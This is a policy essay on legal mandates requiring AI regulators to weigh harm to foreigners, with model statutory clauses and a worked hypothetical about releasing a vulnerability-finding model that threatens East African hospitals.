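The most important part of the mandate is its verb. A law saying that an AI agency "may" consider foreigners protects willing officials from the charge that they exceeded their powers, but it has no effect on officials who aren't interested. "Must consider" forces someone to investigate and leaves a record. Only "must not approve if" can stop a release that the agency would rather allow.

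A mandate with a stronger verb needs a higher threshold of harm, because otherwise almost any widely used model would fail. California's threshold is clear but leaves out deaths that occur one at a time, such as those from missed cancers. A drafter who wanted to include them could count deaths over a year instead.

None of these laws sets a value for w, the weight given to harm abroad. A 2025 presidential order on energy, reproduced in a court filing by Public Justice (2026), instead requires agencies that evaluate a rule's global effects to report them "separately from its domestic costs and benefits". Separate reporting takes little effort and lets legislators apply whatever weight they like, but the agency can publish the figure and ignore it. A fixed weight would make decisions more predictable, but politicians would have to defend a law that, for example, counts a foreigner's death one-tenth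 as much as a resident's.

Notification is simple for APRA because it has only one other country to notify. An AI regulator might have almost two hundred, and some of the information could help attackers. The regulator could tell the authorities most at risk which systems need protection without explaining how to attack them. Executive Order 12114 similarly lets agencies change the content and timing of their documents to protect security or commercial secrets. A broad exception like this can let a regulator avoid the duty, so the law could require it to give the withheld details to a legislative committee.

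Foreign governments are the obvious representatives of people abroad, but many have few AI specialists. Okolo and Raji count about 13 African countries that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. By their account, the African Union's 2024 strategy includes environmental damage and threats to African values among its main concerns. An agency that asked only about weapons and cyberattacks would miss these concerns. The agency could appoint an official to argue for people abroad and consult doctors or engineers there, although that official would still work for the agency.

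Reciprocity can widen or narrow the group that the law protects. Legal Planet treats section 115 as support for counting foreign benefits in climate policy, because doing so could encourage other countries to cooperate. A note in the *Virginia Law Review* proposes judging reciprocity by the benefits that countries provide each other. Kenya would probably fail that test because it has no leading AI developers. But if the condition were only equivalent legal rights, Kenya could meet it by passing a law to protect Americans from models developed in Kenya. That would place almost no burden on Kenya, so a drafter who wants reciprocity without leaving poor countries unprotected should require equal rights rather than equal benefits.

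Finally, the law must settle who can go to court. Executive Order 12114 includes a clause stating that it creates no right to sue. The National Science Foundation could cite that clause when an environmental group tried to use the order to stop it from burning waste in Antarctica, as the decision in Environmental Law Reporter (1991) records. The group won on appeal in 1993, but under a statute, the National Environmental Policy Act, rather than the order. An AI law could let foreign governments and residents' groups ask a court whether the agency followed the required steps, while leaving the judgement about risk to the agency, much as the Dutch Supreme Court did.

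### Three model clauses

The following clauses apply to developers in the agency's own country. They assume that the agency can already approve or block a release, a power that California's officials, for example, don't have.

- Permission: "In deciding whether to approve a model, the Agency may consider serious harm to people outside the country. It must report any estimate of that harm separately."
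- Duty to consider: "Before approving a model, the Agency must assess the risk of serious harm to people outside the country. It must consult the authorities of the countries most at risk, so far as urgency and security allow, and publish its reasons for accepting any remaining risk."
- Prohibition: "The Agency must not approve a model if, despite the developer's precautions, there is a substantial risk that it will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident, wherever they live."

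The prohibition protects residents and foreigners equally, which may make it easier to defend at home. "Substantial" is ambiguous, like "overriding" in the Arms Trade Treaty, so the agency would have to publish guidance on its meaning.

### One release under each clause

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. During testing, the model breaks into a hospital records system. Most hospitals in the developer's country replaced that system years ago, but 300 hospitals in East Africa still use it.

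The agency estimates a 2% chance that criminals will use the model to shut down many of those hospitals at once, killing about 500 patients. That amounts to 10 expected deaths abroad. The expected harm at home, from a few clinics with the old system, is $5 million. The agency values preventing a death anywhere at $10 million. (All the numbers are invented.)

Two precautions are available. A filter that refuses requests about the records system would cost $8 million and halve the risk at home and abroad. Delaying the release by six weeks as well, so that the hospitals can fix the flaw, would cost another $60 million and lower the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.1%.

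Under the permission, an agency that counts only residents can approve the model immediately, because the filter would prevent only $2.5 million of harm at home, less than it costs. An agency willing to use its discretion would require the filter if it gave harm abroad a weight above 0.11. The permission costs almost nothing to administer, and officials who don't want to protect foreigners don't need to evade it. They can avoid even the separate report by not making an estimate.

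The duty to consider requires more work:

1. The agency spends $2 million on assessing which hospitals are exposed and how quickly they could fix the flaw.
2. It warns the software's supplier and the cybersecurity authorities in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, without explaining the attack, and gives them two weeks to respond while other tests continue.
3. Kenya replies that many hospitals have no technical staff and asks for the six-week delay.
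4. The agency requires the filter but rejects the delay. It publishes its reasons, leaving out anything that would identify the flaw.

The agency has a good argument for rejecting the delay. Even if foreign and domestic harm count equally, the delay would cost $60 million and prevent about $47 million in harm, $45 million of it abroad. Kenya could ask a court to check whether the agency considered Kenya's reply, but the court couldn't order the delay merely because it would have decided differently. This clause is weak because the agency could also comply formally by publishing a standard paragraph about foreign risks, consulting too late to change anything, and approving the model without the filter.

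Under the prohibition, the agency would make the same assessment. Suppose its guidance defines a substantial risk as more than 1 in 500. With the filter alone, the risk is 1 in 100, so the agency must refuse approval. Six weeks later the risk has fallen to 1 in 1,000, and the agency approves the model.

| Clause | Likely decision | Cost | Expected deaths abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, if the agency counts only residents | Approve immediately | Almost nothing | 10 |
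| Duty to consider | Approve with the filter | $10 million | 5 |
| Prohibition | Approve with the filter after six weeks | $70 million | 0.5 |

The prohibition is stricter than equal weighting in this case, because the agency must prevent a serious risk even when the precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. The prohibition could also block a model that would save more lives than it endangered. A legislature could add an exception for such models, but developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how many lives their models would save.

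The prohibition also depends on a number that nobody can check. If officials under pressure estimated the risk after the filter at 1 in 600, they could approve the model without the delay. This would be harder if a second team that didn't know the release date made its own estimate. A developer might also give the model to selected customers and claim not to have released it, or release it through a foreign subsidiary. The law would have to define "release" to include private access and make the parent company responsible for its subsidiaries.

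### Staff, rivals and voters

The assessment in the example would require people who understand hospital software, East African health systems and the model itself, and few agencies have such a team. The developer could pay for the first assessment, as companies applying for EPA permits did under Executive Order 12114, but it would have an interest in finding little risk, so the agency would need enough staff to repeat the most important tests. The agency could save money by closely examining only models above a capability threshold and by sharing results with other countries' AI institutes.

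Foreign governments could exploit the duty. A rival might object to every American release to slow American developers, or use confidential warnings to find targets for its own hackers. The law can limit the first danger by setting a short deadline for replies, requiring evidence and giving no foreign government a veto. The agency could limit the second by counting the risk to people in a hostile country without notifying their government. Those people would be less protected, because nobody there could correct the agency's mistakes or prepare for an attack.

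A friendly government might also neglect its own defences if it expected a foreign regulator to hold dangerous models back. In the example, the agency should delay the model only as long as a competent hospital would need to fix its software. If it waited until every hospital had done so, it might never approve the release.

Losing support at home may be the greater danger, because the foreigners the mandate protects can't vote to keep it. Carter's order lasted 33 days, and New York's legislature removed its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models before the ban took effect. A statute is harder to repeal than an executive order, but legislators can still weaken it or refuse to fund its staff.

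The mandate would probably last longer if residents could see what it cost them and why it benefited them. The US Congress gave one such reason in its export control policy, noting that exporting hazardous goods banned at home could affect the country's "international reputation", according to text published by Justia. An AI agency could report each year the cost of protecting foreigners and any attacks or outbreaks that the same precautions prevented at home, though publishing the cost might also give opponents a figure to campaign against.

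### Leaving the task to international bodies

A treaty could spread the cost of precautions among countries and bind rivals to the same rules, which no national mandate can do. It could also give Kenya a right to be heard that the US Congress couldn't withdraw by itself, although the United States could still leave the treaty.

But treaties take time, and the countries that matter most may stay out. The UN began work on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2006, and the treaty took effect at the end of 2014. Even Australia and New Zealand, which trust each other and had only one industry to discuss, needed nearly three years to put their bank supervisors' duties into law. The United States signed both the Arms Trade Treaty and the Espoo Convention but ratified neither.

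National regulators would have to carry out an AI treaty. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, national officials assess each export, and under the Espoo Convention, the government that approves a project consults its neighbours. If a government signed an AI treaty but forbade its regulator to consider risks to foreigners, the regulator couldn't do what the treaty required.

As of late 2026, no UN body appears to have the power to inspect an AI developer or stop a release. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts over American objections. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. The dialogue is a forum for discussion, and its first meeting was scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. Oweke,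 who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN could at least help countries reach agreements on AI in areas such as health and warfare, and at best help to spread enforceable rules.

The panel could still help a national regulator. Section 115 of the Clean Air Act lets an international agency's report start the process, and an AI law could likewise require the regulator to investigate when the panel identifies a serious danger abroad. Countries with few specialists could then raise a concern without testing the model themselves. Congress seems unlikely to give the panel that role soon, given American objections to it, but the EU or Britain could.

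Two countries could also start by passing matching laws that require each country's AI regulator to consult the other's before approving a model likely to cause serious harm in the other country. More countries could join later, including those with no AI developers, if the only condition were passing a similar law.
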